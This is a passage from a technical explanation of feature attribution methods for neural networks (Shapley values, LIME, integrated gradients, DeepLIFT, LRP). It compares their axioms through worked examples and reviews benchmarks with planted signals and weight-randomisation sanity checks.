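The equal split comes from symmetry, which is missing from the list of three. Lundberg and Lee included it in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) but dropped it as redundant in their 2017 paper. However, the three properties as printed in 2017 do not imply symmetry. Suppose we always add "good" first and score each word by the change it makes. The scores are 2 and −5, which sum to −3. They also satisfy missingness and consistency, because consistency compares a word's effect in every combination and each score is one of those effects. Uniqueness therefore needs symmetry as a fourth condition. Few users would object to this, since the scores should not depend on an arbitrary order.

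### A shared form without a shared guarantee

Lundberg and Lee place LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT in the same additive class as Shapley values. Membership depends only on the form of the explanation, so a list of random numbers plus a constant would also qualify. Their theorem implies that any method in the class whose scores differ from the Shapley values lacks at least one of the required properties, so membership alone does not guarantee those properties.

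For example, LIME with its middle kernel width gave the review's words −0.67 and −3.67. Its surrogate scored the review at −2.56 instead of −3, so it lacked local accuracy. LRP's basic rule gave the words −2 and −5, and reached the correct total of −3 only by assigning +4 to the bias.

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) puts Grad-CAM in the same family as integrated gradients because both multiply an averaged gradient by the difference between an input and a baseline. This shared formula helps to compare the methods, but integrated gradients scores always add up to the right total, while Grad-CAM scores do so only for certain final layers, and only before the ReLU is applied.

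### The kernel that turns LIME into SHAP

LIME can produce Shapley values if one changes its weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression must have no complexity penalty and must give each sample the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where M is the number of parts, k is the number present in the sample, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. The weight is infinite when all parts are absent or all are present. In practice, this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two inputs.

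For the review scorer, the intercept must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must sum to −3. Each review with one word has a weight of ½, so the regression minimises

½ (2 − a)² + ½ (−1 − b)², with a + b = −3

where a is the coefficient of "good" and b that of "not". The solution is a = 0 and b = −3, the Shapley values, and the surrogate scores the full review at exactly −3.

LIME with equal weights found the same coefficients, but with an intercept of 1, so its surrogate was off by 1 on all four reviews. The Shapley kernel removes the error on the empty and full reviews, which makes the total correct, but doubles the error to 2 on each review with a single word.

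With more parts, the two kernels weight samples very differently. LIME gives the most weight to samples that resemble the original. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so for ten parts a sample with one part left gets the same weight as a sample with one part missing, and each gets 70 times the weight of a sample with five parts. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 experiments on a decision tree that used ten features, some effects had the opposite direction under LIME's kernel from the one they had under the Shapley kernel. They also found the regression much more accurate than averaging over random orders with the same number of model evaluations.

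### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Shapley values switch on one part at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which changes all the inputs together along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the points b + α(x − b), with α from 0 to 1

At each small step, the change in the output is the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up the steps gives f(x) − f(b), so the scores add up to the correct total.

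In the review scorer, integrated gradients raises the inputs for both words together from 0 to 1, and the ReLU switches on halfway. The slope for "good" is 2 in the first half and −2 in the second, which averages to 0. The slope for "not" is −1 and then −5, which averages to −3. These averages match the Shapley values here.

In practice, software adds up gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off, which uses efficiency to test whether the calculation has converged.

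Signed scores with a correct total can also be added up by group. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. A highlight map can't be used for this comparison because its values have no suitable units.

DeepLIFT is another method with a baseline, which its developers call the reference. It compares each neuron's activation for the actual input with its activation for the reference. For a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio:

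change in the neuron's output / change in the neuron's input

Between the empty and the full review, the input of the scorer's ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. Multiplying this ratio by the −4 in front of the ReLU gives each word −2. Adding the words' direct effects of +2 and −1 gives 0 and −3 again.

This agreement depends on the two words having equal weights inside the ReLU. If the ReLU's input becomes 2g + n − 2, as in an earlier example, the scores of the four possible reviews and the Shapley values stay the same. But the ReLU now switches on two-thirds of the way along the line, so integrated gradients gives −0.67 and −2.33, as does DeepLIFT. These values still sum to −3. Integrated gradients changes because it depends on how the model scores inputs that contain a fraction of a word, which no real review does.

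Sundararajan and colleagues give another example in which two methods' attributions sum to the correct total but differ on individual inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values assign ½ to each input. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

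They had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and it proves narrower versions. One covers methods that follow a path along which no input reverses direction. Among these, integrated gradients is the only one that treats symmetric inputs alike and gives the same scores after a change in the inputs' scale or zero point. This is a good reason to prefer integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, to methods that follow other single paths, but not to Shapley values, which average over many paths.

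### When LRP equals gradient times input

LRP's basic rule divides a neuron's relevance R in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. If a ReLU neuron is on, its output equals its total z, so input i gets

activationᵢ × weightᵢ × R/z

R/z is the neuron's relevance per unit of activation. On the backward pass, the rule multiplies this ratio by the weight, just as a gradient calculation multiplies the derivative by the weight. Neither calculation passes anything back through a neuron that is off. In a ReLU network, the basic rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided each bias receives its own share of the relevance. The epsilon rule approaches these scores as ε approaches zero. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, a result that dates back to a 2018 paper by Ancona and colleagues.

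Even more methods agree when a network has no biases. Doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and DeepLIFT with a zero reference then also equal gradient times input, and all of them have the correct total. Most real networks have biases, and the results differ, as they did for the review (−2 and −5 against 0 and −3). HiResCAM's sum is exact only if the layers above its feature maps have no biases.

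Lundberg and Lee cite a second equivalence, between LRP and DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero. For the rules described here, this requires LRP to leave biases out of the division. A zero input must also leave the neurons at zero, unless one declares their reference activations to be zero. Both conditions hold for the review scorer. The second fails in the example from Achtibat and colleagues, where a neuron has a bias of +3 and its only input contributes −1. LRP without the bias gives the input +2. DeepLIFT gives it −1, because the neuron's output is 3 without the input and 2 with it.

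### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance (equal explanations for equal functions). The review scorer cannot test this, since its two versions differ on reviews with fractional words. They therefore constructed a pair of networks that agree everywhere:

first network: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

second network: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

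If x₁ is at least 1, both networks subtract 1 and the positive part of x₂ from x₁. If x₁ is smaller, both output zero. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT give the two networks different attributions. Working through the rules for LRP shows that whether its attributions differ depends on the bias.

| Method, baseline zero where one applies | First network: x₁, x₂ | Second network: x₁, x₂ |
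|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP basic rule, bias takes its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP basic rule, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP gamma rule, γ = 1, bias takes its share | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 |

The basic rule is invariant if the bias receives its share of the relevance, because the rule then equals gradient times input, and gradients depend only on the function. However, its scores for the inputs then sum to 2 instead of 1. Leaving out the bias corrects the total but makes the scores depend on where the network subtracts the 1. The gamma rule, which many people use in image networks, is not invariant here, and its scores don't sum to 1.

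LRP as a whole is therefore not implementation invariant. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can end at either of two equivalent networks by chance. Someone who wants to know how an applicant's income affects a credit score should not get a different answer depending on which network training produced. A researcher tracing a signal through one particular network has less reason to object, because the signal takes different routes in the two networks.

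### What a correct total is worth

The Shapley values for the review are 0 and −3, but equal scores of −1.5 and −1.5 have the same total. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues use such flat maps in *Soft Local Completeness* to argue that efficiency is too weak a requirement, since rescaling gives any map with a non-zero total the right sum.

They propose to ask for matching sums on many parts of the image instead of only on the whole. Their method, SLOC, covers random sets of patches with black and records how much the class probability differs from that of an entirely black image. For each masked image, the "completeness gap" is

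gap = the recorded difference − sum of the scores of the visible pixels

SLOC fits the scores by minimising the average of gap² divided by the number of visible pixels. Two penalties discourage large scores and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The review scorer shows the effect of this demand. It has three non-empty reviews, which score 2, −1 and −3. The last column of the table sums gap² divided by the number of visible words, leaving out the penalties.

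| Scores for "good", "not" | Gap, "good" alone | Gap, "not" alone | Gap, both words | Weighted sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −1.5 (flat) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0, −3 (Shapley) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1, −2 (best fit) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The flat map now does worst, as Haddad and colleagues intended. But the best word scores sum to −1, while the review's score is −3. Because the words interact, no pair of scores can match all three reviews, and SLOC reduces the errors elsewhere by leaving an error in the total. Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee efficiency.

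SLOC is very close to LIME. Both hide random patches, record the outputs and fit one number per part by least squares. SLOC has no intercept and scores pixels instead of superpixels. It also gives more weight to images with more hidden, while LIME does the opposite. SLOC can reasonably be seen as a surrogate regression whose starting point is fixed at the black image.

Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods, but not with LIME or the regression form of SHAP, the methods most like it. One of their measures inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance and records the difference between the two results. On DenseNet201, an image network, SLOC scored 51.4, Grad-CAM 44.9 and integrated gradients 32.9. This supports their claim that a method can do well without efficiency, since Grad-CAM outscored integrated gradients even though only integrated gradients has an exact total.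 SLOC's lead is harder to interpret, because it learned its scores from partly hidden images, which the test also uses. On a separate benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts, SLOC led by 0.78 to 0.73 on a ResNet and by only 0.88 to 0.87 on a vision transformer.

### The limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, the applicant cannot always learn this from the sign of income's attribution.

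An example with a single input shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, efficiency forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does near 1. Consider four models that start at 0 and are straight lines except for at most one change of slope, at ½.

| Output at 0, ½ and 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | rises |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | none |
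| 0, 1.5, 1 | 1 | falls |
| 0, −0.5, 0 | 0 | rises |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond to an increase in the input in three different ways. The fourth has an attribution of zero even though its output is sensitive to the input. Each attribution correctly compares the model's output at 1 with its output at 0, but doesn't describe what happens just above 1.

The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning efficient, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME or a rescaled Grad-CAM map, because they are not complete. It also assumes that attributions depend only on the model's function, the baseline and the input, so it does not directly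 apply to versions of LRP whose scores also depend on how the network computes that function.

The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image normally does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a few straight pieces elsewhere, as the four models above do. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot, and their attributions do identify the behaviour. The proof is for continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

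The questions concern how the output changes when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. One might ask whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. A test that answers from the attribution alone has a sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, and a specificity, the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both in the worst case over all the possible models and prove that

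specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy the two requirements in the theorem, and the theorem shows that this doesn't make them useful for a particular kind of question. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't show that every SHAP explanation of a trained network is as bad as a coin toss, because knowledge about the data or about how training works could rule out the misleading models.

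Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside extreme cases. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the actual changes in output with what the attributions suggested.

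SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which seldom have much effect alone, so they are weak evidence about whether the methods can find an important region.

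Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this misreading from medicine, a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The proof for continuous inputs may not strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped. But the inference is unsafe for on–off inputs too, as the Shapley value of zero for "good" showed.

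The solution they offer is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, one can try random values in that range and look for a change in the output. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n trials raise no false alarms and have a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and ε is the smallest change that counts. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 evaluations. For one feature, then, a direct answer costs less than a default LIME explanation. For very small changes, the gradient is enough, and they prove that it can answer perfectly whether the output is sensitive.

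*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar title but concerns a different problem, how to rank strongly correlated features. With such features, many models may fit the data about equally well but use the features differently. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once.

### Neighbourhoods and baselines

Another 2022 paper, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, treats attribution methods as local approximations of a model that differ in the neighbourhood they cover. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the paper's result as saying that any method based on perturbing the input has some neighbourhood where its explanation does not match the model.

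The review scorer has such a neighbourhood for every linear surrogate. With a very narrow LIME kernel, the surrogate is wrong on the empty review, while with the Shapley kernel it is wrong on the two one-word reviews. A user who knows which reviews matter can choose between the kernels on that basis, but there are otherwise no mathematical grounds for choosing.

The baseline is part of the same choice. The occlusion scores of −2 for "good" and −5 for "not" do not add up to the difference in output between the full input and the empty baseline, but each score equals the difference between the full input and a baseline that lacks only that word.

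For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the microscope's visible features would affect the explanation. Neither a black image nor random noise contains a signal, but the two can give different maps. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, a baseline of average values generally did worse than one of minimum values, and nothing known in advance would have shown which to use.

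A baseline can also be a distribution, in which case correlations between features can change the attributions. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. The average output is 0.5, and the output for the input (1, 1) is 1. Filling in absent features independently gives x₁ the full difference of 0.5 and x₂ zero. Filling them in with values that fit the features already known gives each feature 0.25, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but the approximations they use assume that features are independent.

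Whether x₂ deserves any credit depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses a converse case, in which variables have no statistical link to the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, so the model computes x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 1, the inputs are 3 and 1, and Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP all give x₂ a score of −1 against a zero baseline. The paper counts such scores as a failure because readers may conclude that x₂ is related to the target. The −1 is correct as a description of the model, which does subtract x₂.

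## Tests on models whose important inputs are known

For a model as simple as x₁ − x₂, a reader can see what each input does and check an explanation against it. A trained network has too many weights for that. Researchers therefore design the data or the model so that they know in advance which inputs the predictions depend on, then score explanations by how well they identify those inputs.

A test needs some reason to believe that the network uses the marked region, and published tests differ mainly in how good that reason is. Knowing where the object is, as in the ImageNet localisation task, is not enough, because the network may rely on something else, like the water around a boat.

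### LIME on models limited to ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people can read directly. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted both models to at most ten words per prediction. LIME then selected ten words for each of 400 test reviews, using 15,000 samples per explanation. For both models and both sets of reviews, its selections included on average more than 90% of the words that the model had used.

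A method that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME avoids this weakness of occlusion by removing random combinations of words.

The test suits LIME in other ways too. LIME switches on and off the same features that the models use, and a logistic regression is additive before its last step, so a linear surrogate has nearly the right form. In a deep image network, superpixels are not features of the model, and the effect of one often depends on the others. High recall on ten-word models is therefore weak evidence that LIME works well on photographs. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the coefficients. If a decision tree uses only four words, LIME can add six irrelevant ones without lowering its recall.

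### Questions about rendered shapes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested explanations of a deep network in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Their benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface, and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so a method that marks every object scores badly. For each of 39,761 simple questions, a mask covers the pixels of the one object the question is about. The network, a 12-layer Relation Network, answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and the researchers scored explanations only for correct answers.

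They used two scores:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the mask / total attribution

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The last two columns of the table cover only questions about large objects.

| Method | Mass | Rank | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
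| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The architecture probably explains Grad-CAM's poor result. The Relation Network combines the question with the image only after the last convolutional layer, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a picture. The question can change the Grad-CAM map only by changing the single weight given to each feature map. If a feature map responds equally to two spheres, Grad-CAM can't highlight one without the other. LRP and integrated gradients don't average over positions, so they can separate the two spheres.

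The comparison also favoured the other methods slightly. For each method, Arras and colleagues chose the version that scored best on these same questions, and the best of ten ways to merge the three colour channels into one. For mass accuracy, the best ways squared the values, which concentrates a map. For example, if an object fills half the image, values of 3 on the object and 1 elsewhere put 75% of the total on the object, and squaring them raises that to 90%. Grad-CAM's map has only one channel, so it skipped this step. But Grad-CAM also came last in rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the values, and squaring positive values doesn't change their order.

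Scores depended greatly on the version of each method. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 in mass accuracy with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black image. LRP did best with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer and very poorly with the epsilon rule throughout. The table shows what the methods can do when well tuned, but someone explaining an ordinary network has no masks to guide these choices. Samek also helped to invent LRP, so it is worth looking for results from other groups.

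To be more certain that the network relied on the object in the question, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour alone, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, with a mass accuracy of 0.87 for LRP and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. For questions about shape, they concede that the network could use shadows, which lie outside the masks.

### Planted features with random labels

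Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a network to use a chosen region. They took photographs of two bird species that are hard to tell apart and assigned new labels by coin toss, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label. A model that ignored the artefact would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting at least 95% of the 200 test labels right.

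The correct region must include every place where an artefact could appear, in photographs of both classes. A network can classify a photograph as negative because the watermark is missing, and a correct map then marks the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier tests overlooked this. They also criticise the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares pairs of models and inputs for which the relative importance of a feature is supposed to be known. They say that in some cases a model could do the task perfectly from the background and ignore the object assumed to be important.

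They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on images with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of total absolute attribution that gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP placed in the correct region. This share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. The remaining 31% fell on pixels that carried no information about the label. At those averages, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it.

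Most methods detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. LIME and other methods that hide parts of the input have this problem because they can cover up a watermark but can't add one to an empty corner. Maps that explain a network's negative answers may therefore be misleading even if the maps for positive answers look right.

SHAP identified larger watermarks more easily, which is unhelpful in practice because people most need explanations for artefacts they would not notice themselves. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between visibility and attribution for the other methods and artefacts.

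In a test on text, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, so the weights barely showed that the network was relying on them.

### Patches generated by the network itself

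In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues construct the input and leave the network unchanged. They start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in a small patch until it has the effect they want on a network trained on ImageNet. To make a "null" patch for class A, for example, they adjust it to raise the score of class B and penalise any change in the score of class A. They check for that change both with and without a second patch that supports class A. An attribution method should then give the null patch no credit for A's score.

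Three other tests use the same technique. In the first, each of two classes has its own patch, so their maps should differ. In the second, a single patch affects only class A, so the map for class B should not mark it. In the third, either of two patches alone produces the full score, like either wheel in the earlier bicycle example, so both should get credit.

| Method | Null patch | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Either patch suffices |
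|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | low | low | low | high |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Gradient map | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |

The first column gives the attribution on the null patch relative to the total, and the second measures the overlap between the two classes' maps. The last two columns are correlations over many images.

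Guided backpropagation has the best score in the last column, but Khakzar and colleagues point out that it also marks the null patch. It marks both patches because it marks nearly everything. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. It ignores null patches, but when either of two patches is enough to preserve the prediction, it marks only one.

Exact Shapley values over the patches would give the null patch almost nothing, but DeepSHAP only approximates them, using DeepLIFT's rules, so that guarantee doesn't apply to it. The result for integrated gradients is harder to judge because the method also passes through images in which the patch is half faded, and the procedure limited the patch's effect only when it was fully present or fully absent. Even then, removing a null patch changed the output by about 7% on average.

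Grad-CAM came near the top in this test, although it came last in CLEVR-XAI. The network here was a ResNet, for which Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU are exact, and there were at most two patches to separate. Its success on the ResNet and its failure on the Relation Network are both what one would expect from the mathematics. Khakzar and colleagues did not test LIME or LRP. Their images of noise look nothing like photographs, but they argue that an attribution should be correct for any input.

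### Spurious signals, with and without a hint

Many planted features imitate spurious signals, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task itself. Real datasets also contain such cues, and finding them is one of the main reasons people use attribution methods.

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated this search with product reviews. They added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user had to choose the better forest from explanations alone. It chose correctly more often with LIME than with the method that removes one word at a time. However, the simulation assumed that the user could recognize every artificial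 feature in an explanation as spurious.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted all birds onto a sky and all dogs onto a bamboo forest, so that the background identified the animal. The network they trained on these images classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, two versions of LRP 0.65 and 0.69, and LIME 0.59. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, scored 0.075.

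They also compared each method's map with a second standard, the ideal map weighted by that method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method now scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. These high scores are weak evidence that the maps are right, because a method can raise its score by matching its own output.

Zhou and colleagues dispute even the first standard. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone. A map that marks the dog could therefore be correct, because showing that the network can use the background doesn't show that it doesn't also use the animal.

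Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend various models for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps of the faulty model marked unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway.

These participants were not told which signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues focused on this situation in a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. A network counted as spurious if adding the signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its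 predictions to that class; for a normal network, the limit was 10%. This test shows directly that the signal changes the predictions, which the 2020 study did not show.

The study covered gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LIME, Grad-CAM or LRP. When the researchers knew the signal and made maps for images that contained it, the maps showed the tag and the stripes but were less reliable for the blur. The maps also sometimes highlighted a signal when the network was a normal one that did not use it, so a bright tag on a map doesn't prove that the network relies on the tag.

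The researchers compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal, to represent a user who doesn't know about it. The maps did not reliably reveal which network was faulty. This is partly due to the test's design, since an attribution can only score what is in the image and so can't highlight an absent tag. Someone who happened to produce a map for a tagged X-ray might still notice the tag.

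An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gives stronger evidence. Only one of the two groups learned about the possible spurious signals in advance. Without this hint, none of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models. Even with it, SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in the experiment, did not help. The only method that helped measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible signals.

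Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people to start with a suspicion, find images that contain the suspected signal and generate explanations for the class it indicates. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a network with a planted signal to check whether a separate set of faithfulness tests leads users to a suitable explanation method. None of this helps with a signal that nobody suspects. Much then depends on which examples people look at, as *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out.

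### Small objects, missing signs and easy cues

Overlap scores depend on the object's size as well as the explanation's quality. Suppose a coarse map can only light up whole squares 16 pixels wide. If the object is 8 pixels wide and lies inside one square, a map that lights up the right square puts only a quarter of its attribution on the object. If the object fills 16 squares, the same kind of map can score 100%. In CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when only large objects counted, matching the gradient map's score. A benchmark with large objects in the middle of the picture can therefore make a coarse method look much better than it would on small ones.

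Most of these scores also ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative. Arras and colleagues convert every heatmap to positive values before scoring it. Zhou and colleagues use absolute values, so their results would be the same if a method reversed every sign. Absolute values can also lower the score of an attribution whose total is correct. If the planted region gets +6 and two areas outside it get +2 and −2, the outside values cancel and the region accounts for the whole sum, but its share by absolute values is 60%. LRP's best setting in CLEVR-XAI produces no negative relevance from a positive score, so its high marks don't show whether LRP can identify evidence against an answer.

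The 2025 comparison of RelP with activation patching, described earlier, comes closer to testing whether scores in transformers have the right sign. Replacing an activation can raise or lower the difference between two logits, and estimates with the wrong sign reduce the correlation with the measured effects. But the comparison tests scores for components inside the model, not for words in the input. To test the scores of words, one could plant a word that counts against a class and check that it gets a negative score.

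A planted signal also has to meet two requirements that are hard to meet together. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* calls for signals that a network verifiably learns but that still look natural. Zhou and colleagues ensure that the network relies on the planted artefact by randomising the original labels, so that the birds carry no information about them. An ordinary network, however, combines many partly reliable cues. When Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, so that the birds and the artefact were both informative, they could no longer say what share of the attribution each should get. They could only compare the results with a range derived from Shapley values, which are themselves one of the disputed definitions of importance.

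## Tests that change the network and watch the explanation

Planted signals require special data, but another kind of test changes the network instead. Replacing the weights a network learned in training with random numbers makes its outputs meaningless, so the explanation of those outputs should change too. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this reasoning into two tests. They pointed out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network, produces pictures much like some published heatmaps, so a map can look sensible without explaining anything.

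### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. They made new maps after each step. Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

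They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four are close to zero for unrelated maps.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as randomisation spread to more layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals on the way back, did not change, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which includes guided backpropagation as a factor. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which had kept both kinds of maps unchanged for early layers. But in their own experiments, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after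 they randomised the last layer, which determines the class scores.

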